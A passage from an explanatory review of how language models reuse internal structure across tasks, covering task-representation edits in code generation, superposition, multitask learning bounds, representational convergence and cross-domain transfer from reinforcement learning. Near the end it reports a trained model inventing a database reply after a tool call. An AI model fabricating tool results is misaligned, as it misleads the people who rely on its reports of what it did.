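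Later studies disagree about how general these vectors are. Luo and colleagues (2025) found task representations that carry over between formats, and even between text and images. Davidson and colleagues (2025) found that a model uses largely different mechanisms, with some overlap, for a task given as an instruction and the same task given as examples. A representation may therefore work for many inputs to a task but still depend on how the task is presented.

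### Editing a program before the model writes it

Computer programs allow a more exact test, because researchers can run them to check whether they work. Christensen and colleagues distinguish three properties of a programming task. The *function* is what the program computes, such as the sum of a number's digits. The *language* is the one the program is written in, such as Java or Rust. The *strategy* is either iteration, which repeats a step in a loop, or recursion, in which a program calls itself on a smaller version of the problem.

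Their hypothesis is that a model's internal activity *Z* is roughly a sum with a separate term for each property:

*Z*(function, language, strategy) ≈ *Z*₀ + *F*(function) + *L*(language) + *S*(strategy)

*Z*₀ is whatever all the tasks have in common. If the formula holds, subtracting the activity for "sum the digits in Rust" from the activity for "multiply the digits in Rust" cancels every term except the two for the function:

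*Z*(product, Rust, *s*) − *Z*(sum, Rust, *s*) ≈ *F*(product) − *F*(sum)

Rust does not appear on the right-hand side, so the same difference should turn a digit sum into a digit product in Java too.

To test this, the researchers needed a place in the model where the activity encodes the task. They ended every prompt with the same words. After a model had read the whole prompt, they blocked its access to the task description, so it had to write the program from the information that had already reached those closing words. They gave 26 models 31 problems in each of ten programming languages, and the models that were best at programming still did well.

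The three best were Gemma-4-31B, Gemma-4-26B-A4B and Qwen3.6-27B. The researchers added RWKV7-13.3B, a *recurrent* network, which carries information about earlier text forward in a fixed-size internal state. As a control, they included Pythia-6.9b, an older model without extensive training on code.

To build an edit from "sum" to "product" for Java, they recorded the activity for both requests in the other languages, subtracted one from the other and averaged the differences. No Java prompt contributed to the result. They then used edits of this kind in three increasingly difficult tests:

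- *Transport* replaces one property and keeps the rest. The prompt requests a digit sum in Java, and the edit should produce a digit product in Java.
- *Installation* supplies a missing property. The prompt requests a Java program without specifying what it should compute.
- *Composition* supplies two missing properties. The prompt names neither the function nor the language, and the researchers add two edits that they estimated separately.

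An edit counted as successful only if the resulting program passed six checks and had the intended property. In the four models that can program well, edits taken from other languages generally had most of the effect of edits taken from the target language. Combining a function edit with a language edit worked well, but adding a third edit for the strategy made success much less likely. None of these edits worked in Pythia, so they do not produce working programs in every language model. Pythia also differs from the other models in size and age, so this result does not show that training on code makes the difference.

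These tests covered only four functions, all simple operations on the digits of a number. The donor prompts (which supplied the edit) also used the same wording in their descriptions as the recipient prompts. When the researchers varied the wording, most edits still worked, but fewer than before.

Two further experiments give separate results for each model. In the first, the researchers had a model read an example program in one language, copied the resulting activity into a prompt with no example, and asked for the program in another language. They counted only the cases in which the model had still been able to write the program after they blocked its access to the example (for RWKV, they did not block access). In the second, they estimated a modification, such as doubling the result, from some functions and applied it to another. None of the prompts used for the estimate shared the function,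 language or wording of the prompt to which they applied it.

| Model | Example carried over to a new language | Modification applied to a new function |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 263 of 282 | 48 of 160 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 248 of 260 | 71 of 160 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 173 of 177 | 88 of 160 |
| RWKV7-13.3B | 307 of 307 | 111 of 160 |

Random edits and edits with the wrong modification never produced the target program. In 48 of RWKV's 49 failures, the program visibly contained the intended modification but carried it out incorrectly.

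Gemma-4-31B apparently stored something more abstract than the text of the example. It repeated the example word for word in 39 of 40 trials when it could still see it. When it could not, it wrote a correct program in 31 of 40 trials, but never the identical one. RWKV, however, reproduced the example exactly in 35 of 40 trials after the transplant, so its state also holds considerable detail.

The simple sum does not always work. One of the invented algorithms adds up a number's digits and then adds the number of digits. When the researchers averaged the activity for this algorithm over several languages, Gemma-4-31B wrote an ordinary digit sum in all ten target languages, because the average had lost the unusual extra step.

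Strategy also depended partly on language. An edit for iteration that came from Haskell, a language with an unusual style, made a model write valid Java, but in a style closer to a Haskell programmer's than to the model's usual Java. Christensen and colleagues therefore add to the formula a correction term for each combination of strategy and language. In Gemma-4-31B, an edit worked on new functions only within a limited range of strengths, so a direction in the activity does not correspond to a function in the same way everywhere.

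### Learning in Python, writing in other languages

If a model represents a function separately from the programming language, teaching it a new function in one language should let it write that function in others. Christensen and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on invented algorithms, one at a time. Each algorithm had nine training examples, all in Python, with three descriptions and three ways of writing the program. One algorithm, "vantril", counts how many different digits a number contains.

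The stronger models could afterwards write each algorithm in more than one of the nine other languages. The control model learned the algorithms in Python but did not write them in any other language, even those it knew. This is evidence of transfer and fits the results of the edits, but the experiment did not intervene on a shared structure. Counting distinct digits is easy for these models, so part of what they learned may have been a new name for a calculation they could already do.

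The edits largely failed in one capable model, Mistral-Small-3.2, when added at the closing words. The researchers note that this model may keep comparable information elsewhere, such as in the description or the code it has already written. Their experiments also excluded reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. When prompts contained more instructions, models needed more closing words to store the task, and for complex programs they also drew on the description again. The evidence for a single, movable representation of a task is therefore strongest for short programs.

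### Equal accuracy with different internals

Christensen and colleagues also trained small transformers on artificial data, so they knew exactly what there was to learn. Each sequence combined one of three functions with one of eight languages. The function determined the pattern of symbols, and the language determined which tokens represented those symbols. All languages used the same tokens 80% of the time and their own tokens otherwise. Runs of blank tokens, which contained no information about the task, took the place of the closing words.

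One version of the transformer could attend only to the current token and the seven before it. Another had *dense* attention, which covers the whole sequence. Both predicted the next token almost as well as possible, with an average loss within 0.001 of the theoretical minimum.

The researchers then ran the composition test on both models. They supplied a function edit and a language edit at the blank tokens and blocked access to everything before them. The short-window model succeeded in 99% of trials, and the dense-attention model in 9%. The short window had forced the first model to pass task information forward before the earlier tokens went out of reach. The second model could always attend to earlier tokens, so it did not have to store the task at the blanks. Even with the correct prompt and no edit, it succeeded in only 8% of trials once it lost access to that prompt.

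The failure with dense attention shows that the blank tokens did not contain a shared representation, but the model may have had one elsewhere. It also shows that two models with the same loss can differ in whether they have a reusable representation at a given place, so accuracy alone is not enough to infer reuse. The success with the short window shows that ordinary next-token training can produce such a representation when many sources share a mechanism. Christensen and colleagues do not claim to have shown that the same cause operates in large language models.

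### One concept for many questions

The programming experiments show one function being reused in many languages. Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that language models also have a broader form of reuse, in which a single representation can supply information to many different kinds of computation. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that a small part of the brain's activity becomes available for speech, deliberate reasoning and flexible use, while most processing remains automatic.

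To find the equivalent of a global workspace in a language model, researchers developed a tool called the Jacobian lens. *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026) explains that the lens measures how internal activity affects the model's later output, averaged over many contexts. This identifies the concepts that the model is ready to put into words at a given moment, whether or not it does so. The researchers call this set of representations the J-space.

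Anthropic gives the example of "France" in its own account of the research. Once the concept is active in the J-space, Claude can use it to retrieve the country's capital, currency or continent. The company also reports that J-space patterns causally affect performance on multi-step tasks, although their activity is weaker than that of other representations. The France example is closer to strict reuse than an overlap between circuits is, because Claude uses the same content, not just the same component, to answer several questions. However, all three answers are facts about a country, so the example on its own shows modest flexibility.

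The researchers also prevented Claude from using the J-space at all. It could still hold a normal conversation but, in Anthropic's description, lost its higher-order cognitive functions. This broad loss is not well explained by the deletion of something every task needs, because fluent speech, correct grammar and the recall of simple facts do not depend on the J-space. Li and Subramani's results suggest that explanation for shared components.

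## Why would training produce shared structure at all?

Gradient descent optimizes only the loss, so it doesn't directly reward a network for reusing its parts. A network with separate machinery for every task could in principle reach the same loss as one that shares. The small transformers of Christensen and colleagues predicted equally well whether or not they kept a reusable representation at the blank tokens. Reuse in larger models therefore needs an explanation. There are two theoretical reasons to expect it. Sharing takes up less of the network's capacity, and it requires less training data.

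### Storing a mechanism once

Suppose a model has to write 300 functions in ten programming languages. If it stores a separate code for each combination, it needs 300 × 10 = 3,000 codes. If it stores one code per function and one per language, it needs 300 + 10 = 310. Adding an eleventh language takes 300 more codes in the first scheme and one more in the second.

Christensen and colleagues make the same argument about the dimensions of a network's activity. Let *K* be the number of sources (such as programming languages) that share a mechanism, *s* the number of dimensions the mechanism takes up, and *u* the number that each source needs for itself:

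separate copies: *K*(*s* + *u*)  one shared copy: *s* + *Ku*

When *K* sources have a mechanism of *s* dimensions in common, representing it once instead of separately for each source saves (*K* − 1)*s* dimensions and supports exactly the same predictions. With 20 sources, a mechanism of 10 dimensions and 5 further dimensions per source, separate copies take 300 dimensions and the shared version takes 110. For the artificial data on which the researchers trained their small transformers, separate copies took about 200 dimensions and the shared version about 20.

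The saving depends on how independent the parts are. Iteration in Haskell differed enough from iteration in Java to require a correction term, and if every function needed its own correction in every language, the total would rise from 310 codes back to more than 3,000. Saving space explains sharing only if the model is short of space, or if gradient descent tends towards compact solutions for some other reason.

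### More features than dimensions

Room does seem to be scarce, because networks encode more features than they have dimensions. They do this by letting the directions for different features overlap, which researchers call *superposition*. Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied it in a very small network that squeezes *n* features into *m* dimensions, with *m* smaller than *n*, and then tries to restore them:

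*h* = *Wx*  *y* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Here *x* lists the strengths of the *n* features, *h* is the compressed activity, and *y* is the attempt to recover *x*. Each column of the weight table *W* is the direction for one feature, *W*ᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, *b* is an adjustable offset, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero.

Three features fit into two dimensions if their directions lie 120 degrees apart. Let each direction have length 1 and let *b* be zero. When only one feature is active, with strength 1, the network computes 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU turns this into 1, 0 and 0, which matches the input. When two features are active together, each with strength 1, the network returns 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so it halves the strength of both. Superposition therefore works best when features are *sparse*, meaning each is rarely active. *Mechanistic Interpretability for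 AI Safety* (2024), a review, describes how the toy network represents more features as sparsity rises.

Elhage and colleagues also measured how much of a dimension each feature gets:

*D*ᵢ = ‖*W*ᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (*Ŵ*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ)²

*W*ᵢ is the direction for feature *i*, *Ŵ*ᵢ is the same direction scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features. In the example, each feature gets 1 / (1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔ of a dimension, so the three use up both dimensions. When the toy networks packed their features efficiently, the shares also added up to the number of available dimensions. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) reports that trained toy models operate close to full capacity. A network that is too narrow for its data may drop some features. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes a range of widths at which directions overlap and some features are still not represented, even though all features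 are equally important.

In a network this full, ten copies of one mechanism displace other useful features, so scarcity favours a single copy. But scarcity also pushes unrelated features into the same dimensions, because they seldom occur together. The direction for a term in Roman law might overlap with the direction for a knitting stitch. Deleting one would then damage the other, even though the two share no computation. So an intervention that harms two tasks may have damaged two overlapping features, which is not reuse in the strict sense.

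### Spreading the cost of learning

Sharing can also reduce the number of examples a network needs. In *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, Baxter (2000) gives the example of reading handwriting, where correcting small rotations and shifts helps to recognise every letter. A learner trained on all the letters can use every image to learn this correction, while one trained only to recognise the letter A must learn it from the images for that task.

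Baxter treats tasks as random draws from an *environment* of related tasks. In his neural-network case, all tasks share a set of *k* features, computed with *W* weights in total, and each task has its own output on top. For a fixed level of accuracy, the upper bound on the number of examples per task behaves like

*k* + *W*/*T*

where *T* is the number of tasks. Ignoring constant factors, a network with 50 features and 10,000 feature weights needs about 10,050 examples to learn one task but only 150 per task to learn a hundred. The tasks jointly pay for the features once. If there are no shared features to learn, *W* is zero and additional tasks bring no saving at all.

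Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2015), in *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, bound the error instead. Their result simplifies to

excess error ≤ *A*/√(*nT*) + *B*/√*n* + √(8 ln(4/δ) / (*nT*))

- The *excess error* is how much worse the learned system does on fresh examples, averaged over the tasks, than the best system of the same form.
- *T* is the number of tasks and *n* the number of training examples for each.
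- *A* measures how many different representations the shared part could compute. A more flexible shared part has a larger *A*.
- *B* measures the same for the parts that belong to single tasks.
- δ is the probability that the bound fails because the training sample was unlucky.

Take *A* = 10, *B* = 1, 100 examples per task and a 5% chance of failure, all chosen for illustration:

| Number of tasks | Shared representation | Task-specific parts | Allowance for luck | Bound on excess error |
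|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 1.69 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.12 |

The error lies between 0 and 1, so a bound of 1.69 guarantees nothing. With 100 tasks, the same number of examples per task gives a useful guarantee. Adding tasks does not reduce the number of examples each task needs for learning its task-specific parts, because examples of other tasks can't replace examples of the task itself.

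The bound is useful only if some representation suits most of the tasks. Maurer and colleagues call this a hope rather than an assumption, because the bound holds either way. If no representation does, the bound guarantees only that the learned system will perform nearly as well as the best one available, which will itself perform poorly.

They also work out when sharing has little or no benefit. In their example, each task is to decide which side of a flat boundary a point is on, and all the boundaries depend on the same *K* features of an input with *d* dimensions. With very many tasks, the bound for shared learning is √(*K*/*d*) times the usual bound for learning each task separately. For 5 features and 500 dimensions, that is one tenth. If the input has about as many dimensions as useful features, sharing gains nothing. The advantage may also require very many tasks, and a safe number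 is well above *K*²*d*, which is 12,500 here.

On new tasks, the error from learning the representation falls roughly as 1/√*T*, where *T* is the number of training tasks. This rate does not depend on how many examples each training task had, so more data on the same tasks does not make up for having too few tasks. The guarantee supports the claim that representations transfer to related tasks, but it covers only new tasks from the same environment, not other kinds of problems.

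In these proofs, the architecture forces all tasks to use the same features. The theory shows that sharing features helps under the right conditions, but a large network can learn separate features for each task. Gradient descent follows the slope of the current loss and doesn't account for the later benefit of sharing.

### Shared parts in small recurrent networks

In 2019, Yang and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which can hold information in its internal state, on 20 related tasks of the kind neuroscientists give to people and animals. Switching off certain groups of units impaired only tasks that shared a step. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo worked out why in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (2024), using networks trained on 15 such tasks.

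In each task, the network receives one or two directions on a circle and has to respond. A separate *rule input* indicates which task it is. In MemoryPro, the network has to wait and then point in the direction it was given. MemoryAnti is the same, except that the network has to point the opposite way.

Driscoll and colleagues looked for *fixed points*, patterns of activity that, once reached, stay the same as long as the input does not change. During the waiting period, these points formed a ring with a place for every direction, so the network could store a direction by settling at its place on the ring. When the signal to respond came, the ring rotated into a position where it affected the output. The researchers call a recurring pattern of this kind, which carries out one computation, a *dynamical motif*.

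A network trained on both tasks used one ring for both. The rule input determined whether the activity moved towards the place for the given direction or the opposite place, and after that, the network handled both tasks the same way. To check that the tasks didn't use two similar rings, the researchers changed one rule input into the other in 20 small steps and tracked the fixed points. The ring shifted smoothly throughout. For two tasks with little in common, the relevant fixed point jumped to a new place, which suggests separate mechanisms, although a different way of blending the inputs might have revealed a smooth path.

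The researchers then set one group of units to zero. Only the tasks with a delayed response got worse, because the ring no longer rotated properly towards the output. Switching off another group affected tasks that require the opposite direction and left the fixed points of the others almost unchanged. One intervention thus impaired several related tasks and spared the unrelated ones, as a claim of reuse requires.

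The networks could also combine old motifs to perform a new task. Driscoll and colleagues trained a network on every task except MemoryAnti and then froze its weights. For the missing task, they trained only a new rule input, which is a list with one number for each unit. The network learned the task quickly. It needed only two earlier tasks, one that taught it to point the opposite way and one that taught it to remember a direction. Networks that lacked the motif for pointing the opposite way learned much more slowly, and some networks did not learn it at all. The method also worked less well for two tasks that compare a pair of stimuli, because no other task had produced the motifs they need.

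Limited capacity does not fully explain this sharing. Networks almost ten times as large, trained without noise, still shared motifs, which surprised the researchers. They suspect that the tasks themselves are the cause, since all of them consist of a few recurring steps, and that gradient descent may contribute. Pressure toward compact solutions could still play a part, because the researchers trained most of the networks with a penalty on large weights and strong activity, which may favour such solutions even when capacity is ample.

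Similar studies also support a link between shared representations and the structure of the tasks. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* describes 20 networks that each learned five kinds of choice. The networks used largely the same dimensions of activity for four of them. They used almost entirely separate dimensions for the fifth, which requires memory because the options appear one after another. *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* reports that networks represent the underlying variables separately even when only a fraction of the tasks closely depend on those variables. These networks are tiny, and their designers built the shared steps into the tasks, whereas nobody knows in advance which steps recur in ordinary text.

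### Do different models arrive at the same representation?

If the tasks determine what a network learns, separately trained networks should end up alike. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that they do, and that capable models are converging on a shared statistical model of the world. Their claim is about similarity between models, but it would also help explain reuse within one model. If there are few good ways to represent the world, tasks about it will tend to need the same representation.

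"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compares two models by giving both the same inputs. For each input, it lists the *k* other inputs whose internal representations are closest in each model, then measures the fraction that appear on both lists. If four of ten nearest neighbours match, the score for that input is 0.4. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on many visual tasks resembled each other, while weak models varied more. The paper also compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours among the captions matched a vision model's neighbours among the pictures.

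Huh and colleagues' main explanation is that every additional task rules out some representations. A network that only has to tell day from night can rely on brightness, but far fewer representations will work if it must also recognise the weather, the season and the type of building. Larger networks should also be more likely to find a good solution if one exists. One result suggests that this convergence can be reversed. Models trained on captioned pictures aligned especially well with language models, but fine-tuning them to classify ImageNet photographs reduced that alignment. Huh and colleagues also note that convergence is limited because different senses carry different information. Touch, for example, can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

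*Stitching* experiments come closer to an intervention. Huh and colleagues describe how Lenc and Vedaldi joined the lower part of one vision network to the upper part of another through a small trained layer. A network trained on ImageNet and one trained on pictures of places performed well when joined. Early layers were more interchangeable than later ones, which fits the finding that early layers transfer more easily.

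Similarity scores can rise merely because models are larger or because researchers search many layers for the best match. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues re-examined the claim that models grow more alike with scale. They shuffled the data to estimate what scores would arise by chance, then corrected for them. According to a summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the upward trend largely disappeared for measures that compare all inputs at once, but remained for measures based on nearest neighbours. Larger models are increasingly similar in which inputs they represent as most alike, but not in how far apart they represent them.

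This correction is itself disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the trend in the overall measures may have disappeared because of how the correction treats the best match over many layers, so whether models converge as a whole is still open. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the philosophical objection that the apparent agreement may partly reflect chance correlations, and calls for studying what a representation does in a task. The agreement on neighbours has survived a correction for chance, which answers part of this objection. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but notes that researchers disagree about what the models are converging towards.

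### Rules of thumb and fractured concepts

Training does not always produce one clean mechanism per skill. Nikankin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each apply a simple rule of thumb. One neuron raises the scores of "5", "05" and "005". They classify it under two heuristics, one for results that fit a digit pattern and one for results between 4 and 6.

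Such rules can combine to give the right answer. For 26 + 35, one neuron might boost results between 55 and 65 and another might boost results that end in 1, and only 61 fits both. Different sums would trigger different rules, which would explain why Li and Subramani found that addition problems shared attention heads and layers but hardly any neurons. A rule about the result could also be reused for subtraction, but the reusable part would then be much smaller than an algorithm, and success on familiar sums would be weaker evidence that the model can do unusual ones. Arithmetic is only one skill, however, and even there gradient descent does not always replace an algorithm with heuristics. The small model that Quirke and colleagues trained kept using an inserted addition circuit when it learned subtraction.

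In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley (2025) make a broader claim. Their *fractured entangled representation* hypothesis is that gradient descent towards a fixed goal tends to produce representations that are both fractured and entangled, even in networks that perform well. A representation is *fractured* when a network splits one concept into disconnected, partly redundant pieces, and *entangled* when those pieces interfere with behaviour that should be independent of them.

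The evidence comes from small networks that each draw a single picture. An open-ended evolutionary search produced some of them, and others learned to reproduce the same pictures by gradient descent. The outputs matched, but the evolved networks mostly represented each concept as a single unit, while the trained networks did not. This is strong evidence that a correct output does not guarantee an orderly representation.

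Evidence from a network that draws one picture is much weaker when applied to large language models. Such a network has only one task, so it lacks the variety that the arguments from economy and from data depend on. Driscoll and colleagues also trained their networks with gradient descent, and those networks learned motifs that the researchers could switch off separately. For large models, the hypothesis is still a conjecture. If it is right, an ability may exist in several partial copies, and changing one behaviour may disturb others that seem unrelated.

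A model may also contain both orderly and disorderly structure. Christensen and colleagues could move a function from one programming language to another as a unit, but they moved only the model's record of which program to write. The machinery that turns this record into working code may still consist of many small rules.

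## Does training on one kind of problem improve the solving of others?

If a model uses the same internal structure for several tasks, training that changes this structure for one task should also affect the others. Developers count on a similar effect when they train a language model on mathematics and hope that it will reason better in general. Since 2025, several groups have tested this in controlled experiments and found large gains in some subjects left out of the training, and losses in others.

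### Learning from checkable answers

These studies mostly use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In the most common method, GRPO, the model writes a group of responses to the same problem, usually 8 or 16. A checker compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and typically awards 1 for success and 0 for failure. GRPO then scores each response relative to its group:

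*A* = (*R* − group mean) / group standard deviation

*R* is the response's reward. If 4 of 16 responses are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right response scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Gradient descent makes the high-scoring responses more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. This training therefore builds on solutions the model already finds occasionally. In supervised fine-tuning, the model can also imitate solutions it would never have produced itself.

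When researchers compare a model's scores before and after training on subjects the training didn't cover, the first score may understate the model's ability. A base model may be able to solve a problem but fail the test because it doesn't put its answer in the place the checker reads. Training on almost anything may correct such habits, and the gain then looks like better reasoning.

### Mathematics training and general ability

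Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 publicly available models tuned for reasoning. Many were strong in mathematics but had not improved in other subjects, and some had become worse in them. Gains carried over to other subjects more consistently in models tuned by reinforcement learning than in those tuned by imitation.

These models also differed in size, data and architecture, so the researchers ran a controlled comparison. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion weights, on one set of mathematics problems in two ways. In the reinforcement learning version, they used only the right answers to determine rewards. In the supervised version, they trained the model to imitate full solutions from a larger model. The table shows average scores on four tests in each group.

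| Tests | Base model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, programming, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tests needing little reasoning (such as conversation and following instructions) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The paper reports an average of 60.0 on other reasoning after reinforcement learning, but the four underlying scores average 51.0. Most of the gain over the base model comes from one planning test, ACPBench, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the same base model scored 54.3 on this test before training on mathematics and 66.1 after. The base model's low score in the first study may therefore be due mainly to how the researchers posed the questions. The average score on the other three tests still rose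 from 36.6 to 46.2, so some transfer remains.

Huan and colleagues measure transfer with an index. They divide each test's gain by its starting score, average these relative gains over a group of tests, and divide the result by the same average for mathematics. An index of 100% means that the other subjects had the same average relative gain as mathematics. The reinforcement learning model had an index of 79.6% for other reasoning. A second imitation model had an index of 741.5%, because it had barely improved in mathematics and its gains elsewhere were divided by a very small number. The raw scores are more reliable because they avoid this distortion.

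The researchers also compared the model's internal activity before and after training. On mathematics problems, reinforcement learning shifted the average activity by 8.5 units and imitation by 19.2. On the tests that need little reasoning, the shifts were 36.9 and 38.2, although one model improved and the other lost more than half its score. The size of the shift therefore doesn't explain the difference in scores on those tests. Without interventions, the gains can't show reuse in the strict sense.

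### Which subjects gain from which

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 7 and 32 billion weights on one domain at a time, using 3,000 problems from each of six domains. The domains were mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, simulation (predicting a program's output, or which input produced it) and questions about tables.

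The model improved at mathematics, programming and science even when it had trained on other domains, but it improved little at logic, simulation and table problems unless it had practised them. Within mathematics and programming, training on other domains helped more on easy tests than on hard ones. Training on a mixture of all six domains worked about as well as training on just the domain being tested, and sometimes better.

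The difficulty of the training problems also affected what transferred. Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained one model on all their mathematics problems and another mainly on the harder ones. The second model scored higher on every mathematics test, including 21.7% against 15.8% on AIME, an American school competition. But it scored lower on the programming test HumanEval, with 73.1% against 82.3%. Optimising a model only for difficult mathematics may therefore make it worse at simple programming.

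The researchers suggest that mathematics, programming and science gain from other training because pretraining text contains so much of them. *When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a model with 4 billion weights. Training on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles raised its score on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by 18 to 26 points. On a test of logic puzzles, the model scored 98% after training on logic, but only 26% to 33% after training on the other subjects. If nearly any kind of training improves mathematics, the training is probably drawing out mathematics that the model has already learned. Neither group tested this by changing the pretraining text, so it is still a hypothesis.

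Gains on puzzles are easy to misread. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a model with 7 billion weights: the base model and one that had already learned to follow instructions. They trained on ordinary mathematics problems and on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. They then tested the models on two kinds of puzzle. In "knights and knaves", some speakers always lie and the rest always tell the truth. In zebra puzzles, the solver uses a list of clues to work out who lives where and owns what.

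| Model and training | HumanEval | MBPP (programming) | Knights and knaves | Zebra puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, untrained | 70.1 | 64.8 | 17.9 | 0.3 |
| Base model, mathematics | 82.0 | 39.2 | 26.7 | 21.5 |
| Base model, Countdown | 23.8 | 35.4 | 21.4 | 21.1 |
| Instruction model, untrained | 82.9 | 62.8 | 10.1 | 31.5 |
| Instruction model, mathematics | 78.1 | 53.6 | 25.0 | 29.7 |

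Li and colleagues conclude that mathematics training improves puzzle solving but impairs programming. In the base model, it raised the puzzle average from 9.1 to 24.1 and lowered the programming average from 67.5 to 60.6, or to 29.6 with Countdown. Ordinary mathematics training raised the base model's score on one programming benchmark, HumanEval, but sharply lowered its score on another, MBPP.

The rise on zebra puzzles may have little to do with logic. Training the base model on programming raised its zebra score to 31.2, about what the instruction model scored without any of this training. Before training, the base model had probably failed to answer in the required form. In the instruction model, mathematics training slightly lowered the zebra score but more than doubled the score on knights and knaves, which is better evidence of transfer. Cheng, Hao and colleagues also tested models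 of the same size that other groups had trained on mathematics. Those models scored 1% or less on zebra puzzles, against 39.4% for their own model, which had been trained on such puzzles. The two studies used different prompts and test puzzles, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

Another difficulty is that a model may have seen test problems during pretraining. In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) avoid this with more than 100 programs that generate new problems and check the answers. They trained a model with 3 billion weights on one category of problem at a time. Training on algorithmic tasks, such as searching and sorting, raised its score in algebra from 23.8% to 52.9% and in geometry from 0.8% to 23.2%. Training on logic raised its score in a category called cognition from 11.6% to 24.9%. A few scores fell slightly. For example, training on algebra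 lowered its score on abstract visual puzzles from 6.5% to 4.2%.

The researchers also trained two models on generated algebra, arithmetic and geometry problems and tested them on MATH, a standard benchmark. Qwen2.5-3B's score rose from 48.5% to 58.2%, while Llama-3.2-3B's rose from 45.1% to 46.2%, a gain barely larger than the measurement uncertainty. The amount of transfer evidently depends on the model as well as the problems.

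### Order effects and games

When a model trains on several subjects in turn, their order can matter as much as the choice of subjects. Yang and colleagues trained their model on mathematics and then science, and it scored 83% in mathematics and 41% in science. When they reversed the order, it scored 78% in mathematics and 25% in science. Training on science alone had given a science score of 38%, so the later mathematics training must have undone part of what the model had learned.

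Training on three subjects in sequence gave average scores from 56% to 69%, depending on the order. Mixing the subjects gave 72%, mainly because of high scores in logic. All these results come from one small model and may not hold for larger ones, but they do show that a final score can hide transfer. The science training may have helped with other subjects before a later stage weakened that benefit, or it may have prepared the model badly for later stages.

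Games differ more from school subjects, because the model has to choose a series of actions and deal with their consequences. In *GLYPHBENCH*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) converted hundreds of video games and puzzles into grids of text symbols. They trained a model with 4 billion weights on 100 of these tasks for 100 steps, then tested it on problems from Reasoning Gym. It solved 63.5% of them, more than the same model without this training and more than models trained on mathematics or programming.

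The researchers take this as evidence that reasoning learned through games can transfer better than reasoning learned from mathematics or code. However, the choice of test may have favoured the games. Reasoning Gym includes games and planning puzzles, which may be more similar to moving through grids than to solving equations.

### The same problems in two models

Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested directly whether the effect of training depends on the model. They used 48,000 of the mathematics problems from Huan and colleagues to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, each for 200 steps. At every step, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 512 problems. The researchers then tested both models in mathematics and on 14 benchmarks in other areas, some of which appear here:

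| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| Calling software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |
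| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
| Deciding when to refuse (WildGuardTest) | 74.0 | 66.3 | 77.1 | 75.9 |

The two models' scores moved in opposite directions on 8 of the 14 outside tests, although on two of those at least one score changed by less than a point. The model family is not necessarily the cause, because Qwen was a base model, while Gemma had already been through instruction training and also improved far less in mathematics.

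Even results for the same base model don't always agree. Huan and colleagues found that mathematics training slightly improved Qwen's ability to follow exact instructions and to spot false statements. Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that both abilities fell by more than six points. So a developer can't safely assume that reinforcement learning on one subject leaves a model's other abilities intact.

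Some losses concern behaviour more than knowledge. In one ToolUse problem, the model had to request five facts about axolotls from a database. Before training, Qwen made one correct request and stopped. After training, it made the same request but then generated a made-up reply and repeated the request, so the checker marked it wrong. Other losses look more like errors of judgement. Given text showing that one magazine dated from the 1840s, the trained model accepted the claim that a modern magazine had appeared first, an error it had not made before training.

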